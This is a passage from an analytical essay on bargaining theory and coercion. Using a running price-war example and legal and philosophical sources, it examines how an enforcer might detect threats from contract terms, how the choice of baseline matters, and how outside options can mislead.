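The proof also requires that each party value each additional dollar less than the last. It fails for parties who care only about the amount of money, as the two firms do, because their split depends on the disagreement payoffs only through the difference d₁ − d₂. Adding 10 to both payoffs leaves that difference unchanged, so every split stays the same as long as the parties still agree, and no amount of data on splits alone would reveal the change.

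### When one side chooses the other's disagreement payoff

Chiappori and colleagues treat disagreement payoffs as facts about the parties' situation. They don't consider parties who choose what to do to each other if talks fail, so the argument that follows is an inference from their assumptions that goes beyond their claims.

A threat to do costly harm breaks the exclusion restriction almost by definition, because whatever makes party 1 dangerous is a characteristic of party 1 that affects party 2's disagreement payoff. Under the price war, that payoff is 10 − 35 = −25, and the 35 depends on how far and for how long party 1 can cut its prices. The problem extends beyond price wars, since in Nash's 1953 model, as Treutlein describes it, both disagreement payoffs always depend on both parties' threats. Unless the parties care only about the amount of money, their best threats can also depend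 on which agreements are available, and so on the size of the pie, which violates the other restriction.

A failed test does not by itself show coercion. The test would fail, as it should, if the damage party 1 can do depends on its spare capacity multiplied by the number of markets in which both firms sell. But it would also fail for two rivals who would simply go on competing if talks broke down, because they affect each other's disagreement payoffs. Party 2 will earn less on its own if party 1 is an efficient competitor, even if party 1 makes no threat.

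Worse, some threats would pass. Suppose party 1 can do 35 of damage to any partner at a cost of 5. Party 1's strength then shifts the split by the same amount whatever party 2 is like, which is the pattern that the exclusion restriction predicts. A researcher who trusts the restriction will attribute the whole net threat of 30 to party 1's own disagreement payoff, because the restriction allows party 1's strength to appear only there. The researcher will estimate (50, 10) when the truth is (15, −25), and will mistake an extortionist for a firm with excellent alternatives.

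Chiappori and colleagues also have a version of the model with random terms, which stand for things that the parties know and the researcher doesn't. A secret threat would be one of these. They can still recover preferences and disagreement payoffs, up to a choice of scale, if the random terms are unrelated to the parties' private characteristics. For threats, this would mean that firms well able to fight a price war threaten one no more often than other firms do. To recover the distribution of the random terms, they also assume, among other things, that the two parties' terms are independent of each other. A price war would violate this assumption because it lowers both parties' disagreement payoffs together. Even if all the assumptions held, the researcher would learn how common random terms of various sizes were across many deals, but not which deals involved a threat.

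The theorems are sound, but the exclusion restrictions they rely on are least likely to hold under coercion. Chiappori and colleagues say that nobody can judge in advance whether such a restriction is reasonable, because it depends on the setting. For a married couple, for example, they say it may be natural to assume that what one spouse would get after a separation doesn't depend on the other's wage, or depends on it only through the terms of the divorce settlement.

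### Measuring a disagreement point and explaining it

Suppose the enforcer overcomes all these obstacles and establishes that the disagreement point was (15, −25). It now knows that party 2 expected to lose 25 a year if it refused, but not why.

Party 1 might have threatened a price war, or party 2 might have borrowed heavily in expectation of the venture, in a year when weak demand cut party 1's own prospects from 20 to 15. The harm could even be deliberate and lawful. Chiappori and colleagues list wage bargaining among the main uses of Nash's model, and a firm's disagreement payoff in wage talks may include its losses from a strike. Someone who estimated that payoff correctly would find a large loss that the workers had a legal right to inflict. In a marriage, an accurate estimate that one spouse expects very little from a breakdown wouldn't show whether the reason was the divorce settlement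 or fear of the other spouse.

One clue in the numbers is that the price war would leave party 1 with 15 instead of 20. A party that is willing to lose money to hurt someone probably wants something in return. By contrast, Kalai and Kalai's hot-dog vendors would go to the beach anyway, and any harm they did each other there would be a side effect. So if the enforcer could show that party 1 had chosen a lower disagreement payoff than it could have had, the enforcer would have good grounds for suspicion.

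An observer can't make that comparison from the split alone, because the split shows neither what party 1 would have earned after failed talks nor what it could have earned if it had behaved differently. And carrying out some threats, such as publishing an embarrassing document, wouldn't lower the threatener's payoff at all.

### When each side hides its own disagreement payoff

So far we have assumed that the parties know each other's disagreement payoffs and only the enforcer does not. Often the parties don't fully know them either. For example, party 2 may know much better than party 1 how badly a price war would hurt party 2.

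van Damme and Lang (2024), in *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information*, consider two parties who each know what every possible agreement is worth to the other but not how the other would fare without one. Both know that some agreement is better for both of them than none. The question is whether the terms can depend on the hidden disagreement payoffs if the parties bargain with full efficiency, which means that they always reach a deal and never waste anything.

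Suppose two firms are splitting 100. Each has an alternative worth either 10 or 40, known only to itself, and the two values are independent. If both alternatives were public, a firm with 40 facing a firm with 10 would get 65. When the alternatives are hidden, a firm with 40 has to claim that it has 40. If that claim brought a better share, a firm with 10 would make it too, and the lie would never be exposed, because the talks always succeed and neither firm has to fall back on its alternative. So a firm can't gain by making claims about its alternative, and it can expect the same share whether its alternative is good or bad.

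This is less obvious when the disagreement payoffs are correlated. If one firm usually has a good alternative exactly when the other has a bad one, a firm with a bad alternative has reason to believe the other's claim to a good one, and the terms could seemingly respond to that claim. van Damme and Lang expected this, but proved that it is impossible when the parties are dividing a fixed sum of money. The parties never waste any of the sum, so whatever one gains by its choice of claim, the other loses. Each can therefore guarantee itself a certain average share, and the two guarantees add up to the whole sum. In equilibrium, no claim a party makes can bring it less than its guarantee on average, because it would do better with the strategy that secures the guarantee. Nor can any claim bring it more, because the other party would then average less than its own guarantee. Every claim made in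 equilibrium therefore brings the same expected share. If each possible alternative also gives a party sufficiently different beliefs about the other side, the split itself must be the same in every case.

Under these conditions, an enforcer can't learn anything about the hidden payoffs from the terms, because the terms don't depend on those payoffs. This conflicts with the standard advice to negotiators to improve their alternative in order to get a better deal. Van Damme and Lang conclude that the advice is incomplete, since an alternative the other side can't verify may make no difference.

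Van Damme and Lang take the disagreement payoffs as given and don't let anyone choose them, so they leave open how far this protects a coercer. Threats work by being known, so if both firms know that party 1 can start a price war and what it would do, that knowledge can move the terms from 55–45 to 70–30 just as before. But the terms can't reflect the part of the threat that only the victim knows. A price war might cost one partner 35 a year and another 80, but if party 1 can't tell them apart and always reaches a deal, it has to offer both the same terms. An enforcer who compared the two contracts would find no sign that a price war would hurt one partner far more than the other.

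The theorem covers only two parties, and it can fail for three if their disagreement payoffs are correlated. It also requires every combination of disagreement payoffs to be possible. If the parties can't freely transfer money, it can fail when both have three or more possible disagreement payoffs and these are correlated. Most importantly, it assumes that talks never fail. With even a small chance of breakdown, the terms can depend on the hidden payoffs, because a party that exaggerates its alternative risks losing the deal. van Damme and Lang find this exception unattractive, since two parties who know that a deal is worthwhile have good reason to reopen talks that have collapsed. But strikes and abandoned mergers are common enough to suggest that real bargaining is not fully efficient, so the agreed terms probably reveal something about each side's hidden payoffs.

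Breakdowns and delays in bargaining are themselves informative. *Identification of Stochastic Sequential Bargaining Models* (Merlo and Tang, 2009) shows that an observer who knows when parties settled and how the sum at stake changed in the meantime can infer how heavily they discount the future, which the agreed split alone does not show.

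## What should the split be compared with?

The skew of 15 that the enforcer found in the two firms' contract depended largely on its choice of reference disagreement point. It chose (20, 10), what the firms would earn with neither a deal nor a price war, and so predicted a 55–45 split. With another reference point, it would have found a different skew, or none. The choice also determines what counts as a threat. To threaten people is to propose to leave them worse off than they would otherwise be, so identifying a threat requires specifying what would otherwise happen.

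The two sides in a conflict can sincerely disagree about what to compare the split with. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the American government considered it normal for Cuba to have no nuclear missiles, so it saw the Soviet missiles there as the provocation. The Soviet government considered it normal for a country to station missiles on an ally's territory, as the United States had done in Turkey. Once Soviet ships were heading for the American blockade, failing to agree seemed likely to lead to nuclear war, and almost any demand looks like an offer when compared with that outcome.

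### One contract under five reference points

The *status quo* is what each party had before the talks. If the two firms have never worked together, that is (20, 10) again. If they are renewing a venture whose profits they used to split 60–40, it is (60, 40). Those payoffs already add up to the whole pie, so the predicted split is still 60–40.

An enforcer could instead ask what the parties would have had if they had *never met*. Suppose that half of party 1's 20 comes from customers it gained through party 2 and would keep if the talks failed. If they had never met, each would earn 10, so the predicted split would be 50–50.

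*Selfish conduct* is what each party would do after a breakdown if it cared only about its own payoff and had no deal left to influence. Game theorists usually model it as a Nash equilibrium, a pair of actions in which neither party could do better by changing only its own action. Party 1 would lose 5 a year by fighting the price war, so it leaves party 2 alone, and the reference point is (20, 10).

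A party's *guaranteed minimum* is the most it can be sure of getting, whatever the other party does. Party 1 can be sure of 20, assuming party 2 cannot hurt it. Party 2 can be sure only of −25, because party 1 might fight. The predicted split is then 72.5–27.5, the upper end of the range that Busch and Wen's formula allowed.

Finally, an *entitlement* is what each party has a moral or legal right to if there is no deal. If the law forbids price wars meant to punish a rival, party 2 has a right to its 10. But if the law lets party 1 cut its prices as far as it likes, the outcome (15, −25) violates nobody's legal rights.

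| Reference point | Payoffs without a deal | Predicted split | Skew of a 70–30 contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never having met | (10, 10) | 50–50 | 20 |
| Selfish conduct | (20, 10) | 55–45 | 15 |
| Legal entitlement, price war illegal | (20, 10) | 55–45 | 15 |
| Status quo, renewing a 60–40 venture | (60, 40) | 60–40 | 10 |
| Legal entitlement, price war lawful | (15, −25) | 70–30 | 0 |
| Guaranteed minimums | (20, −25) | 72.5–27.5 | −2.5 |

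The same contract looks coerced under the comparisons in the top rows but not under those in the bottom two. Party 1 was even slightly generous by the standard of the guaranteed minimums.

Guaranteed minimums are practical because the enforcer needs to know only what the parties could do, not what they would do. But the two minimums in the example could never occur together, since party 1 earns 20 only if it doesn't fight, and party 2 falls to −25 only if party 1 does. This reference point also favours whichever party can do more harm. If the price war would reduce party 2's earnings by 80 a year instead of 35, the predicted split would be 95–5, and party 1 could defend almost any terms.

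The never-met comparison fits the common intuition that a victim of extortion would rather never have met the extortionist. But it also flags deals in which nobody threatened anyone. Here, even an uncoerced 55–45 contract would show a skew of 5, because party 1 benefited from knowing party 2. The comparison would also flag ordinary competition, since a firm that loses customers to a better rival is worse off than if the rival had never existed.

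The status quo is the easiest baseline to observe, because it is in last year's accounts. But if a threat produced last year's terms, a renewal on the same terms will show no skew. People can also end up worse off than last year without anyone threatening them. *Coercion* (2026), a teaching handout on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's work, describes his example of a merchant who raises his prices. The customers are worse off than before, but the merchant has only made them a poorer offer.

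### Threats, offers and the normal course of events

Philosophers call this reference point a *baseline* and have argued about how to choose it since Robert Nozick published an essay on coercion in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* explains that Nozick needed a baseline because threats and offers both take the form "I will do this if and only if you do that." For example, "Your money or your life" could be a robber's demand or a drug company's price for a cure. Nozick argued that a threat makes refusing worse for the recipient than the "normal or natural or expected course of events", and an offer does not.

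By this definition, the price war is a threat if party 2 would normally earn 10. But Nozick showed that "expected" is ambiguous. Kiener's *Coercion*, an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes a case in which a slave owner who usually beats his slave every morning says he won't do so tomorrow if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. Nozick thought that when the two baselines differ, we should use the one the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer not to be beaten at all, so by this rule the proposal is a threat.

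The philosopher Michael Gorr asked why the recipient's preferences should matter only when the baselines diverge, and proposed letting those preferences decide every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that workers would like to be paid for doing nothing and customers would like free electricity. If their wishes set the baseline, firing a worker for shirking or cutting off a customer who never pays would be coercion. An enforcer who adopted this rule would uphold nearly every complaint about a price.

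Alan Wertheimer's book *Coercion* (1987) uses a moral baseline throughout. On his account, a proposal is a threat if refusing would leave the recipient worse off than it ought to be, which often means that the proposer would violate the recipient's rights. The threat coerces only if the recipient also has no reasonable choice but to give in. This handles the slave case well, but the enforcer must settle who is entitled to what before it can measure anything. Even people who want a moral baseline disagree about its content. David Zimmerman's article *Coercive Wage Offers* notes that some would base it on what is best overall as well as on prior rights.

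Moral baselines also have trouble with justified threats. Kiener gives the example of a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot". Many people would call that rightful coercion, but it isn't coercion if only illegitimate proposals can coerce. This may be an advantage for an enforcer, which is looking for threats it should act on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer thought that several baselines are useful and that the choice depends on what is at issue.

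Zimmerman wanted a baseline that involves no moral judgements but takes account of how the recipient came to be in a weak position. Suppose an employer offers a destitute person on an island a job at a pittance. The job is better than nothing, so it looks like an offer. But if the employer has been stopping people from building boats to leave, Zimmerman would compare the job with what the person could have found on the mainland and call the offer coercive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the employer coerces people by stopping them from leaving, and merely exploits that coercion by making the offer.

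The choice of baseline changes the numbers. Suppose party 2 would earn 30 alone, but earns only 10 because party 1 has been keeping other partners away. Zimmerman's baseline is then (20, 30), which predicts a 45–55 split. The 55–45 contract that seemed free of threats now has a skew of 10.

### What the threatener would have done anyway

In *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, the legal scholar Elhauge (2016) replaces the moral question with a factual one. He asks what people who threaten an otherwise lawful act would have done if they had been unable to make any threat. If they would have done the harmful act anyway, they gave a *warning*. If not, the threat was *contrived*, and he argues that courts should not enforce the resulting agreement.

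His leading example is a 1902 American case. A company hired fishermen in San Francisco to work a season in Alaska for $50 each plus two cents per salmon. Once there, they said they would stop work unless the company raised the $50 to $100. The company had invested $150,000 in a cannery and couldn't find replacements in time, so it agreed. The court found that the fishermen had no valid reason to stop and refused to enforce the new terms. Stopping would also have cost them their wages and their passage home, so they would presumably have kept working if they had been unable to threaten.

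Elhauge then supposes that another firm in Alaska had offered the fishermen $90, and that they had too little money for the company to recover damages from them. In that case, they would have left even if a rule had prevented them from threatening to. Such a rule would leave them with $90 instead of $100 and the company with no crew. The demand and the final wage are the same as before, but both sides are better off if the court enforces that wage.

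The general argument compares how the threatener ranks three outcomes: the new terms it wants, the existing contract, and carrying out the threat. It always likes the new terms best. Banning the threat preserves the contract if the threatener prefers the contract to carrying out the threat, but otherwise only ensures the harm. A ban on contrived threats doesn't block any change that is worthwhile overall, because a party that gains more from a change than the other loses can pay the other to accept it. Elhauge adds that even potential threateners benefit from the ban in advance, because a company that expects a hold-up in Alaska will pay fishermen less or won't build the cannery.

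We can ask the same question about the two firms. If party 1 could not use the price war to influence the deal, it would not start one, because it would earn 20 a year without a war and 15 with one. The threat is therefore contrived, and the reference point without threats is (20, 10), the same as under selfish conduct.

Elhauge's test gives a different answer from Nozick's in the slave case. Elhauge reasons that if the owner would beat the slave anyway, a rule against the proposal would only ensure the beating, and that the remedy for wrongful conduct is to punish that conduct more severely. This is a fair point about which agreements to enforce, but it gives "not coerced" a narrower meaning than most people do, since the slave could complain about everything that led up to the bargain but not about the bargain itself.

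The test also differs from Schelling's distinction between threats and warnings, which depends on what the threatener would want to do just before making the threat. Suppose a supplier runs up debts so that it could never pay damages and would now profit from breaking its contract. Since it would already want to break the contract, it is giving a warning by Schelling's definition. Under Elhauge's test, the threat is still contrived if the supplier would not have taken on the debts had it been unable to threaten anyone.

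The speaker's purpose doesn't by itself make an announcement a threat. *Coercion* (2026), a handout on Nozick's essay, describes an employer who announces that the plant will close if the workers vote for a union. This is a threat if the employer would rather stay open and commits to closing in order to influence the vote, and a warning if it would prefer to close and says so only to inform the workers. The disputed case is an employer who would prefer to close but announces it in order to win the vote. Under Elhauge's test this is also a warning, because the plant would close after a union vote with or without the announcement.

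Spite is a harder case, because Party 1 might be angry enough to fight the price war even at a loss, which would make its statement a warning. Elhauge accepts this in principle, but points out that anger is easy to fake and that people can work themselves into a rage to make their threats more believable. He therefore defends the legal requirement of an objective reason for the threatened act, even though this means sometimes misjudging people who are sincerely furious.

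Elhauge acknowledges that the test has an important limit when a deal is worth more to the two parties than any deal with outsiders. They then have to divide a surplus that has no market price. Any price above the least the seller would take reflects a contrived threat by the seller, who would have accepted less if unable to hold out, and any price below the most the buyer would pay reflects one by the buyer. Because both sides have made such threats, the test gives neither a reason to cancel the contract.

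The two firms' joint venture is a deal of this kind. Even at 55–45, party 1 held out for 55 when it would have accepted anything above 20, and party 2 held out for 45 when it would have accepted anything above 10. An enforcer can use Elhauge's test to condemn the price war once somebody has shown that party 1 threatened one. But to predict the split without the threat, the enforcer also needs a theory of how people divide a surplus, such as Nash's, and any error in that theory will show up as skew.

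### Selfish conduct as a fallback

*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* reaches nearly the same reference point mathematically. Its author, Diffractor, proposed an equilibrium as the fallback, with the surplus above it divided evenly. If talks fail, a party that picked its fallback only because the other side hated it will regret the choice. The other side has more reason to take a fallback seriously when it is the party's best response, because the party will carry it out without regret.

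The proposal differs from Nash's threat model only when hurting the other side is costly, as in the price war. It changes nothing for Kalai and Kalai's hot-dog vendors, because their best threat is also their most profitable choice.

Diffractor prefers *correlated equilibria* to Nash equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, the parties follow a shared random signal, such as a coin toss, and neither could gain by ignoring it. Parties who can already carry out any joint plan could easily use such a signal. Computers can also find correlated equilibria quickly, while Nash equilibria can be very hard to compute.

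Diffractor admits two problems with the proposal. One is that a game can have many equilibria. Suppose that after a breakdown each firm could open a shop in a town with room for only one. If one firm opens alone, it earns 40 and the other earns 10. If both open they earn nothing, and if neither does they earn 10 each. Either firm could open alone, so (40, 10) and (10, 40) are both equilibria, and they predict splits of 65–35 and 35–65. A fair coin toss between them predicts 50–50, and a weighted coin can give any other split in that range. A firm that got 65 may have threatened the other, or both may have expected it to be the one to open the shop.

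The other problem arises with three or more parties. The usual way to divide a surplus among them gives each party a share based on what it adds to the groups it could join, which requires an estimate of what each group would earn by itself. That depends on whether the parties outside the group would act as a team, compete with one another or fight, and there is no obvious default for how several selfish parties would behave.

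In a long relationship, as in Busch and Wen's model, party 1 may find it worthwhile to fight a price war if not fighting would ruin its terms in later rounds. The price war is then part of an equilibrium, so an enforcer who accepted any equilibrium as a fallback would have to accept the price war. To exclude it, the enforcer has to ask how party 1 would behave if it had no future bargaining to influence, which is essentially Elhauge's question.

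One commenter on Diffractor's essay suggested using what actually happens when bargaining breaks down as the disagreement point, but noted that nobody sees the outcome of a conflict that the parties avoided. The commenter therefore proposed assuming that talks sometimes fail and using the failures that people do observe. This would make the reference point measurable, but it may be the wrong reference point, because observed breakdowns are evidence of what the parties expected with threats included and don't show what they would have expected without them. For example, if party 1 has fought a price war after every failed negotiation, the record will show (15, −25), and a 70–30 contract will look normal.

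For an enforcer who wants to detect threats, selfish conduct still seems the best starting point of the five. It separates the harm a party would do anyway from the harm it would do only to get better terms, and it doesn't require a ruling on what everyone deserves. But the enforcer has to predict conduct that never happened, and several predictions may be equally good. A party can also change its own costs or tastes beforehand to make a harmful act look selfish.

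### Strikes, boycotts, rescues and blackmail

Strikers usually lose their wages, and they would rarely walk out if striking didn't affect the employer's offer. A strike is therefore as much a threat as the price war if the baseline is selfish conduct, but by the standard of legal entitlement, workers who may lawfully strike are only using a right. The status quo doesn't settle the matter either. When management wants to cut pay in a declining industry, the union will say the status quo is the established wage, and management will say it is a profitable company.

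Elhauge's test doesn't help much with talks over a new contract. One of his examples of a surplus without a market price is an employee whose skills are worth more to the present employer than to any other. In that case, the employer's refusal to pay more is as contrived as the worker's refusal to work for less. The Alaskan fishermen's case differed because they had already agreed to work the season at a set wage, so the court could compare the new wage with the agreed one.

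Boycotts show that a threat can serve a just cause. The black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, who stopped riding the city's buses in 1955 gave up a service they needed in order to change how it treated them. An enforcer who used selfish conduct as the reference would correctly find that they had accepted a loss to put pressure on the other side. An enforcer who used a moral entitlement would say that the passengers had a right to equal treatment, and that the terms they were resisting were the skewed ones. A skew measured from selfish conduct is therefore evidence of pressure, but it doesn't show whether the pressure was wrong.

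Refusals to rescue create the opposite problem, because the person in danger would have died if the two had never met. Elhauge imagines Bill Gates arriving at an emergency room needing immediate treatment, and a doctor who demands $1 billion. Gates would rather pay than die, so the deal leaves him better off than if he had never met the doctor. Elhauge instead compares the deal with what the doctor would have done if she had been unable to make the demand, which is to treat him for her usual fee.

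The US Supreme Court decided a real case of this kind in *Post v. Jones* (1856). The captains of three whaling ships found a fourth stranded in the Arctic just before winter and bought its oil for very little at a so-called auction. Their ships couldn't carry all the oil, so they had no need to bid against each other. The captains argued that they had done the stranded ship no harm, since it was better off than if nobody had come. The Court rejected that comparison. Salvage law already set a default payment for rescuers, and taking the oil at that rate would still have been very profitable, so the captains would have taken it anyway.

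Elhauge notes that this reasoning depends on having a sensible default price. If the rescuers had been searching for wrecks as a business, and the default payment didn't cover the cost of searching, they would not have been there without the prospect of a higher price, so their demand for more would have been a warning. Similarly, a Texas court enforced a promise, made in occupied Greece in 1942, to pay $2,000 after the war for a loan worth about $25. The borrower was probably desperate, but nobody had shown that the rate was above the going rate for such a risky loan.

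In blackmail, the threatened act is often lawful, so a legal baseline may show no threat. Kiener explains that some philosophers who favour moral baselines therefore add that a proposal can be illegitimate because it ties a permissible act to an unrelated demand, as when someone threatens to report another person's crimes unless that person enrols in a clinical trial. In *An Economic Analysis of Threats and Their Illegality*, Shavell (1993) defends banning blackmail because the ban lets people act freely without fear of having to pay to keep embarrassing but lawful conduct secret.

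If the blackmailer would neither gain nor lose by publishing, silence and publication are both consistent with selfish conduct, so the reference is unclear. Suppose the victim would pay up to $1,000 to prevent publication. The predicted payment is zero if the reference is silence and $500 if it is publication. Elhauge resolves the tie by pointing out that publishing usually means collecting evidence, making it convincing and risking a libel suit. Few people would take that trouble without hoping to be paid for silence.

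Elhauge contrasts this with an investigative reporter who would have published the story anyway. If publishing is worth $300 to the reporter, the disagreement point is (300, −1,000), and under Nash's rule the victim pays $650 for silence. Elhauge would not call that agreement coerced, although courts may still cancel it because the public loses the information, as they do when the secret is a crime. So a $650 payment to the reporter shows no skew, while the same payment to a blackmailer who would otherwise have kept quiet shows a skew of $650.

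## How do outside options mislead an enforcer?

An enforcer that uses selfish conduct as its benchmark must also find out when each party would receive its payoff without a deal. For example, party 1 might earn 20 a year on its own. It may keep earning this during the talks, or it may have to give up on party 2 before it can earn anything. The disagreement point is 20 in both cases, but the contracts can differ. An enforcer that confuses the two cases can accuse an innocent firm or clear a coercive one.

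Economists use the term *outside option* for what a party gets if it leaves the talks for good. They distinguish it from what the party gets while the talks continue.

### Why a poor outside option may change nothing

Suppose two parties have 100 to divide and earn nothing while they talk. Party 1 can leave and get 30 elsewhere, while party 2 has nowhere else to go. A quick way to predict the split is to put the 30 into the disagreement point. Party 1 then gets 30 plus half of the remaining 70, so the split is 65–35. In *An Outside Option Experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) objected that economists had often done this naively. They compared the result with a prediction from a step-by-step model of the talks.

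Their model builds on the one Rubinstein used to derive the even split. The parties take turns proposing a division, and whoever receives an offer can accept it or make a counteroffer in the next round. Suppose whatever they eventually get loses 1% of its value with each round of delay. If the proposer keeps x, the other party could refuse, become the proposer a round later and keep x then, which is worth 0.99x now. The proposer therefore has to offer 0.99x for the other party to accept. If the total is 100, x is about 50.25 and the other party gets 49.75. As the loss from delay shrinks, the split approaches 50–50.

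Suppose party 1 can leave and collect its 30 whenever it receives an offer. It never will, because refusing and making a counteroffer is worth 49.75. Party 2 knows this and offers what it would have offered anyway. But if party 1 could get 60 elsewhere, it would leave rather than accept less, so party 2 would offer exactly 60 and keep 40. Using 60 as party 1's disagreement payoff would instead have predicted an 80–20 split. The general result, called the *outside option principle*, is that an outside option affects the terms only if it is worth more than the party would get without it, and then raises the party's share only to the option's value (Osborne 2018, *ECO2030*, lecture slides on game theory).

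Both predictions can be written as Nash products. The first maximises (x₁ − 30) × x₂, which gives 65–35. The second maximises x₁ × x₂ among the splits that give party 1 at least 30, which gives 50–50. Ray and Vohra (2024), in *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats*, show that Nash's axioms allow either formula. The choice depends on whether a party gets the same payoff when nobody has agreed on anything as it does after going off alone, which is a fact about the negotiation that the axioms don't determine.

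Subtracting the 30 is correct in two situations. In the first, party 1 earns the 30 throughout the talks, so it loses less by waiting. In the second, talks can collapse by accident. Suppose each refusal carries a 1% risk that an outside event ends the talks and leaves party 1 with 30 and party 2 with nothing. By Osborne's formula, party 1 gets 65.2 if it makes the first offer and 64.8 if party 2 does. The size of a party's fallback affects what refusing is worth because a party that refuses an offer may be forced to take its fallback. An outside option is voluntary, though, so a party that would do better by staying can ignore it.

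### Accusing the innocent and missing the threat

An enforcer who knows about the 30 but not how party 1 would come by it can go wrong in either direction:

| | Party 1 earns 30 throughout the talks | Party 1 gets 30 only by leaving |
|---|---|---|
| **Split without any threat** | 65–35 | 50–50 |
| **Enforcer who expects 65–35** | Finds no skew | Suspects party 2 |
| **Enforcer who expects 50–50** | Suspects party 1 | Finds no skew |

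In both cases of false suspicion, the skew is 15. An enforcer who doubles it, as Nash's formula suggests, infers a net threat of 30 that nobody made. Even an equal split can incriminate party 2, because an enforcer who thinks party 1 was entitled to expect 65 will wonder why it settled for 50.

The same mistake can lead an enforcer to miss a real threat. Suppose party 1 can get its 30 only by leaving the talks, and threatens to do 35 of damage a year while they last, at a cost to itself of 5. The threat moves the split from 50–50 to 65–35. An enforcer who has put the 30 into the disagreement point would expect a 65–35 split without any threat, and so ends the investigation.

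The 55–45 benchmark for the two firms depends on the same distinction, because it assumes that they keep earning 20 and 10 while they negotiate. If each has to keep its factory idle until the talks end, those earnings are outside options, and neither exceeds half of the pie. The predicted split is then 50–50, so the 70–30 contract has a skew of 20 instead of 15.

The principle can also help an enforcer who knows that the firms bargained in this way. The enforcer could then reject one innocent explanation for the 70–30 contract, that another partner had offered 50 a year to party 1. Party 1 would presumably have to abandon party 2 to accept, so the offer is an outside option. It would not have raised party 1's share, because party 1 could already expect 55 without it. The other partner would have had to offer 70 to explain a share of 70.

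### Harm during the talks and harm after them

If party 1 fights a price war during negotiations, waiting becomes more expensive for party 2 than for party 1, which is how the split reaches 70–30. A strike puts pressure on an employer in the same way. Threats of this kind leave evidence in the agreed terms.

An outside option can limit the damage from a threat. If party 2 would lose 80 a year in the price war, Nash's formula predicts a split of 92.5–7.5. But if party 2 could end the war by leaving and earn 10 alone, it would refuse 7.5, and the split would be 90–10. Party 2 has no such protection if the war would continue after it left.

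Suppose instead that party 1 threatens a price war only if party 2 leaves permanently. This lowers party 2's outside option from 10 to −25. Party 2 was going to get 45 and did not intend to leave, so the terms stay at 55–45. An enforcer would find no sign of the threat, but party 2 would have lost nothing by it.

An enforcer can miss coercion when the victim has a good alternative. Suppose another firm offers 60 a year to party 2. Without threats, the split is 40–60, because party 2 would otherwise leave. Party 1 then threatens to wreck any venture between party 2 and the other firm, so that party 2 would earn only 10 from it. If party 2 believes the threat, the alternative is no longer worth taking and the split goes back to 55–45. Party 1 has gained 15 a year by coercion, but the contract looks the same as one between two firms that had no other partners and made no threats. An enforcer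 who doesn't know about the other offer has no reason to investigate.

Even an enforcer who does hear about it can't measure the threat by doubling the skew. Party 1 threatened to do 50 of harm and moved the split by 15, so doubling gives 30. Had it threatened to cut the other offer only from 60 to 50, the split would have moved by 10, the full amount of the harm, to 50–50, and doubling would have given 20. As long as party 2's outside option is worth more than 45, each dollar of harm to it moves the split by a dollar. Below 45, further harm doesn't move the split, so the enforcer can infer from the skew only the least harm that party 1 could have threatened.

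All of this assumes that neither party is committed to leaving the negotiation. If party 1 could bind itself to walk out and fight unless party 2 accepted its first offer, party 2 would have to choose between that offer and a payoff of −25. Party 1 could then demand the whole 100. A binding ultimatum has a very large effect on the bargaining outcome, although few real parties can make one.

The timing of the exit matters too. In the model above, a party can leave only when it is answering an offer. Osborne notes that if it can also leave just after the other side refuses its offer, there can be many equilibria with different properties. Sloof (2005), in *Opting Out*, compared bazaars, in which only the party answering an offer can walk away, with "high-tech markets", in which the proposer can too. In theory, threatening to delay is nearly worthless in high-tech markets because the other side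 may leave, so whoever makes the first offer should get significantly more than in bazaars. Sloof's experiment largely supported this prediction. An enforcer would therefore need to know when each party could have left, as well as what it could have got elsewhere.

### When the outside option is another negotiation

So far the outside option has had a fixed value, but often it is a deal with someone else, who will bargain too. Abreu and Manea (2025), in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, study a seller with one item and two possible buyers. In each round the seller chooses a buyer to bargain with, and a coin toss decides whether the seller or that buyer proposes a price. Everyone knows what the item is worth to each buyer.

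Suppose a seller has an item worth 100 to one buyer and 60 to another. The outside option principle predicts a sale to the first buyer at 60, since the seller could get close to that from the second. Abreu and Manea confirm this for patient parties whose behaviour doesn't depend on what happened in earlier rounds. If behaviour can depend on the past, any price from 50 to 100 is possible. The item may even go to the buyer who values it less, or sell only after a costly delay.

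Prices below 60 arise when everyone expects the seller to return to the buyer she has just failed to agree with. A buyer who refuses an offer has little fear of losing the item to the other buyer, so the competition that should have pushed the price up to 60 disappears. Prices above 60 arise from a threat to waste time. If the first buyer refuses a high price, the seller will spend several rounds in fruitless talks with the second buyer before returning. She has reason to carry out this threat because everyone expects her to get a worse price if she returns early.

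This second mechanism works even if the second buyer values the item at only 30. The principle then predicts a price of 50, but the first buyer might pay 80. By the standard of selfish conduct, the pointless talks with the second buyer are a threat, though a very mild one, because the seller wouldn't hold them if they had no effect on the price. An enforcer who saw only the price would find a skew of 30 and couldn't tell whether the seller had kept the first buyer waiting or threatened to burn down his warehouse.

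Abreu and Manea show that the outside option principle holds again if a failed negotiation with a buyer doesn't sharply raise that buyer's chance of getting the item relative to the other's, and if the seller never approaches a buyer hoping the talks will fail. They find both assumptions plausible but leave researchers to judge whether the assumptions suit a particular market. The range of possible prices also narrows if the seller meets buyers at random instead of choosing them. If the buyers value the item at 100 and 30, the only possible price for a patient seller is then 50. If they value it at 100 and 60, the price can still be as high as 100 or somewhat below 60.

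An outside option can hurt the party that has it. In Wickelgren's *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, a seller doesn't know how much a buyer values the goods, and a buyer with a low valuation can signal it by delaying an answer. If the seller can break off talks and sell on the open market, the buyer has less room to send that signal. Buyers with high valuations then become less willing to accept at once, and the seller ends up worse off. This result departs from the outside option principle, under which, as van Damme and Lang note, a better alternative sometimes helps its owner and never hurts.

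### How people divide the money in experiments

Binmore and colleagues tested the principle, which they called "deal-me-out", in laboratory bargaining with alternating offers and outside options. It did well compared with "split-the-difference", which puts the outside option into the disagreement point.

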